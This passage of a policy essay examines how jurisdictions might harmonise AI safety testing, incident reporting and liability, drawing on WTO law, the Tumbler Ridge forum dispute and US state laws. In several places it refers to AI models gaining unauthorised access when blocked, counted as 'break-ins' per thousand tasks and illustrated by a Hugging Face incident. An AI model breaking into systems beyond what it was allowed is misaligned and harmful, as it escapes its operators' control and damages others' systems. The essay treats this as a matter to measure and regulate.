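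Regular trials of testing laboratories could help countries trust each other's certificates. An organiser might give every laboratory the same model, altered so that it gains unauthorised access in 2% of tasks where it is blocked, without telling them the figure. A laboratory that measured a rate of 6% in 1,000 runs would have to correct its method before other countries accepted its certificates. A country that found a serious fault would also need the right to stop recognising certificates immediately.

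### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have already agreed to rules that favour common standards. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use a relevant international standard as its basis, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's legitimate aim. If a regulation serves an aim such as safety and follows the standard, the WTO presumes that it does not obstruct trade unnecessarily. Governments should also consider accepting equivalent foreign rules, and must accept foreign test results whenever possible if they consider those results as reliable as their own.

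The EU once allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines", although an international standard let Peru use the name for another species if the label made the difference clear. Peru won a World Trade Organization dispute over the rule in 2002 because the EU had not based it on the standard. If ISO published a test for break-ins, a country that required a very different one might have to defend it in the same way.

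Under WTO rules, an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a group that countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. An ISO standard would meet this requirement more easily than guidance from a network of ten institutes, which would probably fail it.

The larger uncertainty is whether the agreement applies to AI models, because it covers products but not services. A robot that contains a model is a product, but a model used over the internet looks more like a service, and nobody has settled how to classify downloaded weights. The EU notified its draft AI Act under this agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought at least part of the act concerned products. The WTO's separate agreement on services gives international standards much less weight.

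The same chatbot could be treated as a product in an EU injury claim and as a service in a trade dispute. A government that wins the trade dispute might not gain much, because the losing government can often block the ruling by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

### Which court should hear the Tumbler Ridge cases

Differences between laws matter most when the laws of two jurisdictions apply to the same event. The Tumbler Ridge attack happened in British Columbia, but the plaintiffs say OpenAI decided at its offices in California not to call the police. If courts in the two places disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to call, the outcome could depend on which court hears the case.

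In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the claims over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting so that they could go ahead in British Columbia. It argued that witnesses and records were in the province, and that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

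British Columbia does not want the cases heard in its courts. Its government filed its own suit in California that month, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In November, the province argued that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, was in the United States (Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

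The individual plaintiffs said on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They also warned that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with very little compensation (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

An American court may dismiss a case that it has the power to hear if a foreign court is available and much more convenient. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which concerned a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that foreign law being less favourable to the plaintiff should not normally carry much weight, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is no remedy at all. The families' point about compensation may therefore not be enough to prevent dismissal. The Court also held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight.

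The location of the evidence is a better argument for keeping the case in California, but only for part of it. The evidence of what the reviewers knew and who, if anyone, overruled them is in California, while the evidence of what the police would have done with a warning is in Canada. OpenAI's appeal to British Columbia's interests is also weaker because the province itself is asking to stay in California. The court could reasonably decide either way.

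Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on the motion for 17 December 2026, according to Infobae. As of early December, she had not ruled. If she keeps the cases, that would not make OpenAI liable. It also would not necessarily mean Californian law applied, because an American court can apply foreign law to an injury abroad.

OpenAI took the opposite position on location when news publishers sued it for copyright infringement in Ontario, Canada, over the use of their articles. It argued that the United States was clearly the better place to hear the case. The Court of Appeal for Ontario rejected that argument, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions are not necessarily inconsistent, since the evidence in the copyright case is different. But a company with customers in many countries can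 often find a plausible reason to prefer another country's courts.

The Ontario ruling also makes it harder for a developer to avoid foreign courts. The judges held that OpenAI could be carrying on business in Ontario without an office there. The evidence included its contracts, its advertising and its use of Ontario users' data, according to Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026).

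OpenAI had also warned that American and Canadian courts could make inconsistent findings. According to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026), the court replied that the concern is conflicting decisions on the facts of the same case, and that courts in the two countries may answer new legal questions differently. Liability law is therefore likely to keep varying between countries even if governments agree on tests and reports.

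### What common rules would save and what they could cost

If six jurisdictions each required their own three-week, $3 million evaluation, a developer would save $15 million if they all accepted a single one instead. This would matter most to small developers. If the evaluations had to be done one after another, the developer would also save 15 weeks, which is longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

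Common rules would also close gaps, such as a threshold that covers a model in Europe but not in California, or a report that never reaches the country where the victim lives. But countries might agree on the weakest rule. If four governments want limits of 1, 2, 5 and 20 break-ins per 1,000 tasks, and each can veto anything stricter than its own choice, the common limit will be 20. This does less harm if any country may still set a stricter limit, but if the agreement forbids that, the three more cautious countries would have been safer without it.

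New York has already dropped stricter rules to bring its frontier AI law much closer to California's. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The final version has no such ban and much lower fines.

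The earlier version of New York's law also defined a safety incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted without a user's request in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York replaced this with California's definition. Californian officials later decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that definition, so both states' laws may have the same gap. The shared definition gives developers consistency, but it also prevents officials from comparing how well the two definitions work.

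A common reporting format looks like the best place to start, because it requires little of governments and helps them learn from one another's incidents. Common test methods could follow. Governments can wait to set common limits until there is better evidence about which ones prevent harm, and those limits should leave countries free to set stricter ones.

### One federal law or several state laws

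US politicians are also debating whether a national law should replace differing state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked for a proposed national law to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

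Supporters of a single federal rule say that developers cannot follow 50 different laws, and that national security is a federal responsibility. The second argument is strong, because a state emergency office is an odd place to first report that a model can help make a biological weapon. The first is weaker, because only a few states have frontier safety laws and they copy one another's definitions. The main differences for developers are the deadlines, New York's registration and fees, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

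Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states while the country has no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the federal government to use California's experience as evidence for a federal policy. The need for that evidence is a good reason not to end the state experiments before they produce results.

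New York and California can also let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following federal requirements. New York's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer that follows the designated requirements then satisfies New York's reporting duty, as long as it sends the state a copy of each report. California's SB 53 has a similar provision.

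This provision uses the equivalence method, which removes duplication while keeping the protection, but it covers only incident reporting and only federal rules. A report to the EU's AI Office would not count, however detailed. Extending the provision to foreign reports would be a modest change and would give developers a reason to use a common form.

The main disagreement is over who judges whether the federal rule is good enough. The states' provision would keep their own reporting duties in force if the federal law were weak, whereas if Congress barred state laws altogether, the weak federal law would be the only one left.
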